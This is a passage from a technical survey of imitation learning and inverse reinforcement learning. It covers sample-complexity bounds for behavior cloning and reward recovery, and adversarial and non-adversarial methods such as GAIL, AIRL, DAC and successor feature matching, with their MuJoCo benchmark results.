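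The proof assumes that the learner knows the environment, and that the expert's action can lead from any good state to any other in one step. A real robot can't move between arbitrary poses in one step, so the theorem offers a plausible mechanism for the Hopper result but doesn't cover Hopper itself. Xu and colleagues also found that the mechanism fails completely in environments where every state leads only to itself. There, the learner can't infer anything about earlier steps from later ones, and the worst-case loss is H√(S/m) again.

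### Cloning with one rule for every step

Most cloned policies use a single neural network throughout a run. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this makes cloning much less sensitive to run length than theorists had believed.

A simplified version of their argument counts whole runs instead of single steps. Suppose the learner chooses among P deterministic policies, one of which is the expert's. Consider a candidate that would depart from the expert at some point in a run with probability q. It agrees with all m demonstrations with probability (1 − q)ᵐ. The chance that any such candidate survives is at most P(1 − q)ᵐ, so, except with probability δ, every survivor has q ≤ log(P/δ)/m. Until the first departure, the learner's run and the expert's are the same. The learner's own runs therefore go wrong with this same probability q, and a run that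 goes wrong costs at most H:

loss ≤ H log(P/δ) / m

With 20 states, two actions and the same rule at every step, there are 2²⁰ candidate rules. About 170 demonstrations are enough to keep the loss to at most a tenth of the largest return, with a 5% chance of failure, whether runs last 100 steps or 1,000. Foster and colleagues' own theorem also covers learners that assign probabilities to actions and are trained with the usual logarithmic loss, but its constants are larger, so it gives about 1,400 demonstrations.

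This is consistent with the result of Rajaraman and colleagues. If the expert may follow a different rule at each step, there are 2²⁰ᴴ candidates. The logarithm of that number is proportional to H, so the loss again grows with H².

The design of Xu and colleagues' 20-state test weakens it as evidence against cloning. Their cloned policy kept a separate table for each of the 1,000 steps, so one demonstration gave each table only one example. The expert's best action was the same throughout, and a learner with one shared table would almost certainly have seen every good state in that demonstration.

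The results on simulated robots are harder to reconcile. Foster and colleagues cloned an expert in Walker2d, a two-legged relative of Hopper, and found that the loss as a share of the return didn't depend on the length of the run. On Hopper, with one demonstration, Xu and colleagues found that it did. Part of the reason may be that both robots have continuous actions. A learner almost never reproduces a real number exactly, so every run departs from the expert's actions and the argument above doesn't help. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that, in continuous action spaces, neither the logarithmic loss nor a count of mismatched actions is enough for imitating a deterministic expert under deterministic transitions.

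Random choices by the expert also make cloning harder. For a general class of policies, the worst-case loss then falls with √m instead of m:

loss ≤ about H √(log P / m)

Cutting the loss to a tenth now takes a hundred times as many demonstrations, rather than ten times as many. Foster and colleagues proved that this slower rate is unavoidable in general, though it improves if the expert's random choices make little difference to the return. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers a learner that has to match the noise-free version of a noisy expert. The number of demonstrations must then grow in proportion to H, even if the learner can interact with the expert.

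The bounds also assume the designer has a short list of candidate policies. Sometimes the designer can only narrow down the expert's value function, the return the expert expects from each action. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) constructs environments where the list of possible value functions stays short, yet any learner that cannot practise needs data in proportion to the number of states.

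Foster and colleagues found a two-state environment in which the expert uses one rule and every learner loses at least a constant times H/m, even if it knows the transition probabilities and can query the expert. Even with practice or knowledge of the environment, therefore, no IRL method can improve on cloning's dependence on H and m for every class of policies. An IRL method can still need fewer demonstrations than cloning on a particular task if its features or its knowledge of the environment rule out most of the candidate policies.

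### When the learner cannot copy the expert

Most of these guarantees for cloning assume that the expert's policy is among the learner's candidates. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, point out that this is often false for robots. A self-driving car may not recognise the hand gestures that human drivers respond to at junctions, and a humanoid robot's joints differ from a person's. Such a learner will make some mistakes, and it needs practice to find out which ones are serious.

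In this case, the main limit is computation rather than the number of demonstrations. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a learner that knows the environment and compares every pair of available policies against the demonstrations. The number of demonstrations it needs grows only with log P. Some loss remains however many demonstrations it sees, and the amount depends on how close the best available policy's occupancy measure is to the expert's. But comparing every pair is impossible when the available policies are all those a neural network can represent.

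The amount of practice is a much bigger problem. Using a 2024 theorem by Jia and colleagues, they show that some tasks with H steps require a number of queries to the environment or the expert proportional to 2ᴴ to get within ¼ of the best return. For 50 steps, 2ᴴ is about 10¹⁵. The result holds even if the expert can report the exact value of any action. So without further assumptions, no IRL algorithm can avoid compounding error in every environment while keeping the amount of practice manageable.

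Some IRL algorithms reduce the practice a learner needs by starting it in states taken from the demonstrations, which usually requires a simulator. The learner doesn't have to search for those states, but it can waste effort on ones it can't reach on its own. For example, a robot might learn to complete a backflip from the halfway point without ever being able to get there.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues proved that their own algorithm of this kind, GUITAR, avoids compounding error under a condition they call reward-agnostic policy completeness. It concerns how well the available policies can improve on one another. Take any available policy π and any reward r that the learner might consider. Let A(s, a) be the gain from taking action a in state s and then following π, compared with following π from the start. The completeness error is

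ε_Π = max over π and r of { E[ max over a of A(s, a) ] − max over π′ of E[ A(s, π′(s)) ] }

where the averages are over the states the expert visits. The first term chooses the best action separately in each state. The second has to use a single available policy π′ for all of them.

For example, suppose a robot's camera can't distinguish two junctions that the expert visits equally often. Turning right at the first or left at the second earns 1, and the opposite turns earn nothing. A robot that could tell the junctions apart would earn 1 on average, but this one has to turn the same way at both and earns ½. The completeness error is therefore at least ½. In other tasks, the error can be zero even if the robot can't copy the expert's actions, provided other available actions are just as good.

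With unlimited demonstrations, GUITAR's loss is at most

H ε_Π + H² ε + H √(log R / n)

where ε is the error of the reinforcement learning step, R is the number of candidate rewards and n is the number of rounds. More practice reduces the last two terms. If ε is at most 1/H and ε_Π doesn't grow with the length of the run, the whole loss grows only in proportion to H. At worst, ε_Π equals H and the loss is quadratic again. An earlier version of the paper, by Espinosa Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors*, also covers limited data. Its bound includes a term that falls with the square root of the number of recorded state-action pairs.

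The condition would be hard to check on a real robot. The maximum is taken over every reward in the class, including rewards that no expert has, so adding candidate rewards can raise ε_Π but never lower it.

### Recovering the set of possible rewards

Recovering the reward is harder than matching the return. Because many rewards explain the same behaviour, some theorists instead estimate the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the expert is optimal. This takes a manageable number of samples in a small environment. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) proved in *Reward Compatibility* that a large environment can require at least one query to the expert for every state, even if the reward and the transitions are both weighted sums of known features.

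In the proof, each run starts at one of S junctions and ends after the driver turns left or right. The only feature is whether the driver turned left, so the reward has one unknown weight θ between −1 and 1. If the driver turns left everywhere, any θ from 0 to 1 explains it. If the driver turns right at one junction and left at the rest, only θ = 0 explains it, because no other value makes both turns optimal. A learner that has seen left turns at all but one of a million junctions still can't tell which set of weights is correct.

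Lazzati and colleagues replace this yes-or-no test with a measure of how badly a reward fits, which is the expert's loss under that reward:

(best possible return under r) − (expert's return under r)

In the junction example with θ = 1, a driver who turns right at one of a million equally likely junctions has a loss of only a millionth, so the reward is only slightly wrong and the learner no longer has to find that exception. The paper's own example is a diner who picks a muffin over a cake. The feasible set excludes both a reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake, which is off by 0.01, and a reward of 0 for the muffin, which is off by 1, without distinguishing between them.

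Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, first explores the environment without any reward. When someone later proposes a reward, it calculates the best possible return from the exploration data, averages the expert's return over the demonstrations, and accepts the reward if the difference is below a threshold. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 3,500 demonstrations are enough to estimate the expert's return to within H/20 with 97.5% confidence for a single reward fixed in advance, whatever the number of states. Their bound for exploration is much larger. With 20 states, two actions and 100 steps, its leading term is about nine million practice runs for an overall error of H/10.

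This makes compatibility useful for checking a reward someone already has in mind, but not for choosing between rewards. A reward of zero everywhere still fits perfectly.

### Recovering a single reward

Maximum-entropy methods pick out one reward because they assume a particular kind of randomness in the expert. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a standard version, entropy-regularised min-max IRL. It looks for the reward that minimises the gap between the expert's score and the best policy's score, where each score includes a bonus for randomness. Their analysis assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows the environment.

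They proved that two errors shrink in proportion to 1/m, where earlier results for this kind of IRL had given 1/√m for the excess risk. One is how much further the learner's distribution over whole runs diverges from the expert's than it would under the best available reward. The other is the squared error in the reward weights, weighted by how much each error would change behaviour. The result doesn't require the demonstrations to cover every state, and it holds even when no reward in the class explains the expert exactly.

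The rate is less impressive than it looks. The second measure is squared, so the error in the weights themselves shrinks as 1/√m, as in most statistical estimates. The divergence also differs in scale from the return. When the expert acts at random, a divergence of 1/m generally guarantees only that the loss of return is at most about 1/√m, so the theorem is consistent with Foster and colleagues' lower bound.

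Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's proof also shows that when each action has only one possible outcome, their IRL method gives the same answer as cloning restricted to policies that some reward in the class would produce. In that case, IRL needs fewer demonstrations than unrestricted cloning only because of this restriction.

When the learner doesn't know the environment, it needs practice runs as well as demonstrations. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves an error rate of 1/m + 1/K for an adversarial method with m demonstrations and K practice runs, even if the expert acts at random. Earlier methods for equally general problems needed about 1/ε² of each to reach an error of ε, so reducing the error tenfold took a hundred times as much data, compared with ten times for this method. The faster rate comes from penalising large rewards and policies that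 stray from a reference policy. It applies to the gap with these penalties included and their strength fixed, so it doesn't show that the return without penalties improves as quickly.

### Learning from several imperfect experts

Most of these reward-recovery results use one expert. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume several imperfect experts, with an upper limit on how much return each loses. Each limit rules out some rewards, and the learner keeps those that satisfy all the limits.

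The street example shows why this can help. If a perfect driver goes home, the café's reward r could be anywhere between −9 and 1. Suppose instead that one driver parks at the garage and another at the café, and that each loses at most 1 compared with the best policy. The first driver's limit implies that r is at most 1.14, because if the café were worth more, going home would lose more than 1. The second driver's limit implies that r is at least 0.86. Together, the two imperfect drivers narrow r to a range 0.28 wide, compared with 10 for the perfect driver.

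Kim and colleagues proved that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of remaining rewards, and gave an exact condition for when the set shrinks. It always shrinks if the new demonstrator spends enough time in unfamiliar states and has a low enough limit. They also proved that the remaining rewards nearly agree with the best policy if either some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally or their combined limits rule out every seriously wrong reward. The second condition can hold even when all the demonstrators are far from optimal.

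They also constructed datasets on which maximum-entropy IRL and a method based on ranking the demonstrators keep a fixed error, while the error bound for their own method becomes as small as desired. Likelihood methods tend to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, even if it is a mistake.

The method relies on the limits being correct. If the café driver in fact loses 3, the learner will exclude the true value of r. The theory also assumes each demonstrator's occupancy measure is known, so it does not give the number of demonstrations needed.

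### Planning less far ahead

A learner with few demonstrations can sometimes do better by planning over a shorter horizon than the expert does. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) explain that this reduces overfitting. A learner that looks far ahead can produce more policies by adjusting the reward, so it is more likely to find one that fits a small dataset by chance. Small errors in the reward also add up over a longer horizon.

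They return to discounted rewards, where a smaller discount factor means a shorter horizon. The expert is deterministic and optimal for a discount factor γ₀, the learner uses γ, and each reward is between 0 and 1. With N recorded state-action pairs, S states and P possible policies, the loss from any state is at most

2/(1 − γ)² · √( log(S P / 2δ) / 2N ) + (γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ))

The first term is the error from limited data, which grows quickly as γ approaches 1. The second is the error from looking less far ahead than the expert, which is zero when γ = γ₀.

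Take an expert with γ₀ = 0.9, 20 states, two actions and a 5% chance of failure, and allow all 2²⁰ policies at either horizon:

| Recorded state-action pairs | Bound with γ = 0.9 | Bound with γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 5.5 |

The shorter horizon has the better guarantee with the smaller dataset, but the expert's own horizon does with the larger one. No policy can lose more than 10 in this example, so the bounds for 5,000 pairs are too loose to predict performance and explain only the direction of the effect. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu therefore choose γ by cross-validation, which tests each value on demonstrations held back from training. Their experiments on four tasks agreed with the theory.

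### Goals, assumptions and rates

The table leaves out constants and most logarithms. As before, m is the number of demonstrations, H the length of a run, S the number of states and P the number of candidate policies.

| Goal | Source | Main assumptions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the return by cloning, with a separate rule for each step | Rajaraman and colleagues | No practice, finite number of states | Loss of S H²/m |
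| Match the return by cloning, with one rule throughout | Foster and colleagues | Deterministic expert among the candidates | Loss of H log P / m |
| The same, with an expert who acts at random | Foster and colleagues | Expert among the candidates | Loss of H √(log P / m) |
| Match the return in a known environment | Rajaraman and colleagues | Deterministic expert, finite number of states | Loss of H √(S/m) or S H^1.5/m, whichever is smaller |
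| Match the occupancy measure | Xu and colleagues | Known environment, fatal mistakes, good states all connected | Loss of 1 or √(S/m), whichever is smaller |
| Match the return without being able to copy the expert | Espinosa-Dice and colleagues | Unlimited demonstrations, resets to the expert's states | Loss of H ε_Π, plus terms that practice reduces |
| Match the expert on a regularised objective | Zhou and colleagues | Fixed penalties, K practice runs | Gap of 1/m + 1/K |
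| Find every reward that explains the expert | Lazzati and colleagues | Rewards and transitions linear in known features | At least S queries to the expert |
| Check how well one given reward fits | Lazzati and colleagues | Exploration of the environment | Error of H/√m, plus the error from exploration |
| Recover the reward weights | Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | Known environment, linear reward, random choices rewarded | Squared error of 1/m |
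| Narrow down the reward using imperfect experts | Kim and colleagues | Known limits on each expert's loss, known occupancy measures | No rate in m |
| Learn a reward with a shorter horizon | Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu | Deterministic, optimal expert, N state-action pairs | Loss of 1/((1 − γ)² √N), plus the cost of the shorter horizon |

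## Simulated control tests of adversarial methods

Most of the bounds above apply to environments with few states or to learners that choose from a short list of policies. Adversarial imitation became known for needing few demonstrations through results on harder tasks, in which a neural network controls a simulated robot. Much of the evidence comes from one set of tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

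### How the benchmark works

The standard tasks reward a robot for moving forwards. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two, Ant has four, and Humanoid has a roughly human body. At each step, Hopper's policy receives 11 numbers describing the robot's state and outputs 3, while Humanoid's receives 376 and outputs 17.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used a protocol that many later researchers copied. They trained an expert by reinforcement learning on each task's own reward and recorded its runs. The learner saw the recordings but not the reward, which Ho and Ermon then used to score its policy. They scaled the scores so that a policy that acts at random gets 0 and the expert gets 1, and plotted them against the number of demonstrations.

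Each demonstration is a small sample of a run. A good expert's run lasts about 1,000 steps, according to *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), but Ho and Ermon's demonstrations contained about 50 state-action pairs each. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) replicated this by keeping every 20th step. Four demonstrations therefore contain about 200 state-action pairs.

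This subsampling makes the tasks harder, mainly for cloning. Kostrikov and colleagues acknowledge that cloning is competitive with adversarial imitation when it has full recordings. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) reported that cloning usually failed with one demonstration and matched the expert with ten. In *Rethinking ValueDice* (2022), Li, Xu and colleagues trained a cloning policy on a single complete run with weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, and it nearly matched the expert. Without the penalty, it did well early in training and then got worse as it overfitted.

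Li and colleagues attribute this to the simulator, where transitions are almost deterministic and every run starts in nearly the same pose, so a learner that copies one complete run will stay close to it. For deterministic environments with finitely many states, the bound on cloning's loss is S H/m, compared with S H²/m in general. Subsampling removes this advantage because the learner no longer has examples for most of the states along the run.

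The benchmark is good for comparing methods on the same sparse recordings, since the true reward gives an exact score. It is weak evidence that cloning needs more demonstrations when the recordings are complete. It also provides little evidence about tasks with random outcomes, varied starting positions or human experts.

### From maximum-entropy IRL to a discriminator

Ho and Ermon started from maximum causal entropy IRL and asked what policy would result from learning a reward and then training on it. The derivation below uses rewards in place of their cost functions.

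1. IRL looks for the reward r under which the expert does best compared with all other policies. Those policies get a bonus H(π) for randomness, and a function ψ(r) penalises some rewards more than others:

   max over r of { E_expert[r] − max over π of ( E_π[r] + H(π) ) − ψ(r) }

2. A policy's return is its occupancy measure ρ multiplied by the reward and summed over all state-action pairs. The problem becomes

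   max over r, min over π, of Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π) r − H(π) − ψ(r)

3. The set of possible occupancy measures is convex, which allows the minimum and maximum to change places:

   min over π of { −H(π) + max over r of [ Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π) r − ψ(r) ] }

4. The term in square brackets now measures how far the learner's occupancy measure is from the expert's. The choice of ψ determines what kind of distance it is.

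If there were no penalty ψ, a reward could magnify any mismatch without limit, so the learner would have to match the recordings exactly and avoid every state-action pair missing from them. The older methods are special cases in which ψ allows fewer rewards. If ψ allows only weighted sums of features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, the distance is between feature expectations, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. If the weights must instead be non-negative and add up to 1, the result is Syed and Schapire's game.

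Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) allows any positive reward, but penalises rewards that are low on the expert's own state-action pairs. With this choice of ψ, the distance becomes

max over D of E_expert[ log D(s, a) ] + E_π[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ]

This is the standard objective for training a classifier. D(s, a) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon use D for the opposite probability.) The best possible discriminator is D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π). Substituting it into the objective gives, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only when they are the same.

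In practice, GAIL alternates between two small updates. It runs the current policy and adjusts the discriminator to separate the new data from the demonstrations. It then improves the policy slightly, using the reward

r(s, a) = −log(1 − D(s, a))

If the expert visits a pair three times as often as the learner does, the best D is 0.75 and the reward is 1.39. If they visit it equally often, the reward is 0.69. If the expert never visits it, the reward is 0. Unlike Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, GAIL doesn't solve a full reinforcement learning problem in each round.

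### What GAIL achieved with four demonstrations

The table converts Ho and Ermon's results to percentages, with 0 for the random policy and 100 for the expert. "Feature matching" is a version of Abbeel and Ng's method that trains a neural network policy.

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | Feature matching | GAIL | Cloning with the largest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −4 | 21 | 101 | 84 (25 demonstrations) |
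| Hopper | 4 | 1 | 100 | 101 | 95 (25) |
| Walker2d | 4 | 0 | 54 | 73 | 24 (25) |
| Ant | 4 | 39 | −46 | 76 | 77 (25) |
| Humanoid | 80 | 13 | 53 | 107 | 59 (240) |

GAIL has a large advantage over cloning on all five tasks, but its advantage over feature matching depends on the task. On Hopper, feature matching did as well as GAIL. On Ant, feature matching did worse than acting at random, probably because no weighted sum of its features explained how the expert walked.

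Each of these scores comes from 50 runs of a single trained policy, so they are noisy. On Walker2d, cloning scored 89% with 11 demonstrations but 24% with 25, and the extra data probably didn't cause the drop. GAIL also did worse than cloning on Reacher, a simpler task with a two-jointed arm. With four demonstrations, cloning scored 82% and GAIL scored below the random policy. With 18, cloning scored 98% and GAIL 89%.

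GAIL also needed a lot of practice. Ho and Ermon ran it for 25 million steps on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant, and for 75 million on Humanoid. The first four tasks therefore took about 125,000 practice steps for every recorded decision in the smallest dataset. The experts had needed a comparable amount of practice to learn from the true reward, so demonstrations removed the need to write a reward but did not reduce the practice.

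### Reading a reward off the discriminator

GAIL doesn't produce a reward that anyone can reuse. Once the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, and every action earns the same. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this with a method called AIRL, which restricts the discriminator to the form

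D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / ( exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s) )

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here π(a | s) is the learner's own probability of taking the action, which is already known, so training only has to find g and h. The policy receives the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s). The −log π(a | s) term rewards randomness, so the policy update is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with f as the reward.

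Suppose training succeeds and D is 0.5 everywhere. Then exp f equals the expert's action probability, so f = log π_E(a | s). For an expert who follows the soft version of the softmax model with β = 1, this logarithm equals Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the soft value of the state. If each action has only one outcome and the true reward depends only on the state, then

f = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

This has the same form as g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), so g is the true reward and h is the value function, apart from constants. The h terms are the potential shaping described earlier, and giving h its own network keeps that shaping out of g.

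The proof also requires a condition that Fu and colleagues call decomposability. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, and chains of these links must connect every state to every other. The street satisfies this condition because a car in cell 2 can reach cells 1, 2 and 3, and a car in cell 3 can reach cells 2, 3 and 4.

Suppose instead that the car must change cells at every step. It then alternates between odd and even cells, so no cell leads to both kinds. Subtracting 1 from the reward in odd cells and adding 0.9 in even cells would leave the driver's behaviour unchanged. If the true rewards are 1.5 for the café in cell 3 and 1 for the garage in cell 4, AIRL could learn 0.5 and 1.9. When the car later gets a handbrake and can stay put, the learned reward favours parking at the garage, even though the true reward favours the café.

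In random 16-state environments where the true reward depended only on the state, AIRL recovered it. When Fu and colleagues let the learned reward term g depend on the action as well, g absorbed the shaping, and a policy trained on g in a changed environment did only slightly better than chance. They also trained an Ant to run, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130, well below the 316 for one trained on the true reward but above the −59 for the policy GAIL had learned on the original Ant.

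Making the reward depend only on the state can also make imitation worse. On HalfCheetah with the robot unchanged, state-only AIRL scored 892, while the unrestricted version scored 1,840 and the expert 1,811. The unrestricted version performed about as well as GAIL over four tasks. On Ant, for example, it scored 1,239, compared with 1,359 for GAIL and 1,538 for the expert. All these imitation tests used 50 demonstrations, so they do not show how well AIRL works with fewer.

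A learned reward can also fail in places the expert never visited. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave a maximum-entropy method four demonstrations of an agent moving to the centre of a square. The learned reward was high only near the recorded paths, so it gave little guidance to an agent that started elsewhere. Their alternative adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it reproduces the expert's actions. In difficult tests with new starting points and goals, it succeeded more than twice as often as the methods they compared it with.

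### Cutting the practice tenfold

GAIL learns only from runs of the current policy and discards them after each update. Kostrikov and colleagues' Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) keeps all past transitions in a replay buffer and trains both the policy and the discriminator on them, recomputing the rewards as the discriminator changes.

This changes what the discriminator compares, because the buffer contains behaviour from every earlier policy. In principle, each old transition should have a weight reflecting how likely the current policy is to produce it. These weights are hard to estimate and can make training noisy, so Kostrikov and colleagues left them out and found that the method still worked well.

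DAC reduced the practice needed by an average factor of 10. With four subsampled demonstrations, it outperformed GAIL in every environment tested when both were limited to one million steps. Both methods had the same demonstrations, so the improvement is only in how much practice is needed.

### Rewards that favour long or short runs

Kostrikov and colleagues also found that some of GAIL's success had little to do with the demonstrations. A run of Hopper ends when the robot falls, and GAIL implicitly gives a reward of zero from then on. How the robot values falling therefore depends on whether the rewards before it are positive or negative:

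| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), used in GAIL | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Prolong the run |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | End the run |
| log D − log(1 − D), used in AIRL | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | End the run early in training, when D is usually low |

To measure the effect, they fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the Hopper agent earned a reward of 0.69 for every step it stayed up. Without any demonstrations, it reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed behavioral cloning. GAIL's result on Hopper is therefore partly due to its reward being positive. This objection doesn't apply to HalfCheetah, where every run has the same length.

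The positive reward does harm in tasks that the expert finishes quickly. Suppose the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the run ends, while the learner goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The best discriminator gives 0.5 for the move from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the move to the goal and 0 for the move back. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78, while the detour earns 2.44. The discriminator can't prevent this by penalizing the move back, because the lowest reward it can give is zero.

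In a simulated task where a robot arm had to reach a block as fast as possible, a learner with this reward failed completely, even with 600 full human demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by adding an extra state that the agent enters when a run ends and never leaves. The discriminator learns a reward for that state too, so ending a run can be good or bad depending on what the expert did. With this change, their learner learned the task quickly.

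Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, confirmed the bias in a much larger experiment. They trained more than 500,000 agents while varying over 50 design choices, with 11 subsampled demonstrations per task. On tasks where runs can end early, GAIL's positive reward did much better than the alternatives, but this advantage disappeared when the extra state was added.

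### Overfitting and unstable training

With only a few demonstrations, a discriminator can memorise the expert's recorded states instead of learning to recognise good behaviour. It then gives everything the learner does the same low score, so the learner gets no signal about how to improve. Fu and colleagues found that this problem was worst in an earlier method whose discriminator classified whole trajectories, because each demonstration then counts as only one example.

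The usual remedy is to regularise the discriminator, which limits how sharply its output can change or how closely it can fit the data. Orsini and colleagues compared seven options and found that spectral normalisation, which caps how much each network layer can amplify its input, did best overall. A gradient penalty designed for adversarial training did only slightly worse, but so did dropout and weight decay, which are standard in supervised learning. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, well-tuned agents achieved excellent results with no explicit regulariser. Regularisation mattered more on Humanoid and on tasks with a simulated hand.

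Training can also be unstable because the reward changes whenever the discriminator does. Ho and Ermon had suggested starting from a cloned policy to reduce the practice needed. When Orsini and colleagues tried this, the policy usually deteriorated quickly because the discriminator and the network that estimates future reward both started from random settings. Starting this way gave very little overall gain in most environments.

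ValueDICE, introduced in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, shows that a benchmark can hide a method's instability. With one demonstration, it matched or beat DAC on every task except Walker2d. When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten subsampled demonstrations, ValueDICE failed but DAC still worked. They attribute the failure to ValueDICE's lack of a target network, a slowly updated copy of the value network that steadies training. On complete demonstrations, ValueDICE behaves much like cloning, which doesn't need a target network.

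### Which design choices mattered most

Some of the largest effects in Orsini and colleagues' experiment came from details that papers often treat as minor. Rescaling the robot's observations to a standard range often mattered more than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning algorithm, though it could help or hurt depending on the task. The three algorithms they tested that reuse past experience performed about equally well, and all needed far less practice than PPO, which mostly doesn't reuse it. Without a regulariser, the discriminator worked best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's.

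Orsini and colleagues also compared recordings from trained agents with recordings from people on two hand tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. AIRL's reward worked best with the agents' recordings, but GAIL's worked best with the human ones. With human recordings, hiding the actions from the discriminator also helped, and regularisation became more important. People paused and chose when to end the task, so the learner could not match their behaviour exactly. The researchers suspect that GAIL's reward works better in this case because the divergence it minimises has an upper limit, whereas AIRL's can grow without bound when the learner does something the expert never does.

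Two tasks are too few to establish which reward is better for human data, but these results cast doubt on rankings based only on synthetic experts, including most of those above.

The experiment is a limited guide to practice because Orsini and colleagues judged every setting by the true reward, which a designer who needs demonstrations usually doesn't have. They also scored agents on their average performance during training, which favours fast learners. Because they used 11 demonstrations throughout, the results show how to make adversarial imitation work with that number, but not how few would be enough.

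### Adding supervised guidance

Adversarial methods are still an active area of research, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis treat them as one of the two main branches of imitation from recorded states and actions. Some researchers combine them with cloning throughout training instead of only at the start. *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning* (Jena, Liu and Sycara, 2020) does this for GAIL to reduce the practice it needs.

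Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-AIRL*, did the same for AIRL. Their method, H-AIRL, trains the policy on a weighted average of two losses:

(1 − α) × AIRL's policy loss + α × cloning loss

The cloning loss measures how far the policy's actions are from the expert's. If α is large, the policy may copy the expert so quickly that the discriminator has little to learn from. H-AIRL therefore adds varying amounts of random noise to the policy's actions within each batch, so that the discriminator receives a mix of near-expert and perturbed actions. An optional third component, with weight β, trains the learned reward to match the true reward on the expert's data. When the true reward is unknown, β is zero.

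Silue and colleagues compared H-AIRL with AIRL on five tasks from Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Gym: Pendulum, Ant, HalfCheetah, LunarLander and MountainCar. Over ten random seeds, H-AIRL learned faster and varied less between runs. The researchers then trained new agents using only the learned rewards. In most tasks, agents trained on H-AIRL's reward scored higher or learned faster than those trained on AIRL's, and they generally matched or came close to agents trained on the true reward.

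Silue and colleagues also tested H-AIRL and AIRL on heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which the only reward comes at the end of each hand. Both methods learned from more than a million decisions in an online poker dataset. The researchers trained one agent on each learned reward and played it against a standard agent trained on the actual winnings. The H-AIRL agent won 96 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, while the AIRL agent lost 693. Professional players regard 50 as a meaningful margin.

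The poker result is evidence that a learned reward can help when the true one is sparse, but the learners had far more than a few demonstrations. The recordings also contain no folds, because players who fold don't reveal their cards. For the Gymnasium tasks, Silue and colleagues report neither the number of demonstrations nor the value of β, so the curves don't show whether H-AIRL needs fewer demonstrations than AIRL or whether it had help from the true reward. They also didn't compare H-AIRL with cloning alone, and cloning could account for some of the faster learning. H-AIRL also lacks AIRL's guarantee that the learned reward is free of shaping, so its reward may not transfer to a changed environment.

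## Simulated control tests of methods without an adversary

Much of the engineering in adversarial imitation goes into stabilizing the competition between policy and discriminator. Some methods remove this competition. They use the gap in features directly to guide the learner, limit how much the policy or reward can change in one round, or reward the learner for staying close to a demonstration. Several of these methods reached good scores with one demonstration, but not all of them produce a reusable reward.

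### Following the feature gap

Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, went back to Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching feature expectations. Their method, SFM, relies on successor features, which are the discounted feature totals that a policy collects on average after taking action a in state s:

ψ(s, a) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s and a₀ = a

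Averaging ψ over the starting states gives the policy's feature expectations, μ(π). A neural network can learn ψ from single steps, because ψ(s, a) must equal φ(s) plus γ times the successor features of the next state and action.

If the reward is w · φ(s), the value of an action is w · ψ(s, a). Any choice of weights therefore gives action values immediately, with no new reinforcement learning problem to solve. SFM uses the current gap as the weights:

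w = μ_E − μ(π)

Among all weight vectors of the same length, this one makes the expert's lead over the learner as large as possible. An adversarial method would train a network to find it, whereas SFM gets it by subtraction. The policy then moves in the direction

E[ ∇ log π(a | s) × w · ψ(s, a) ]

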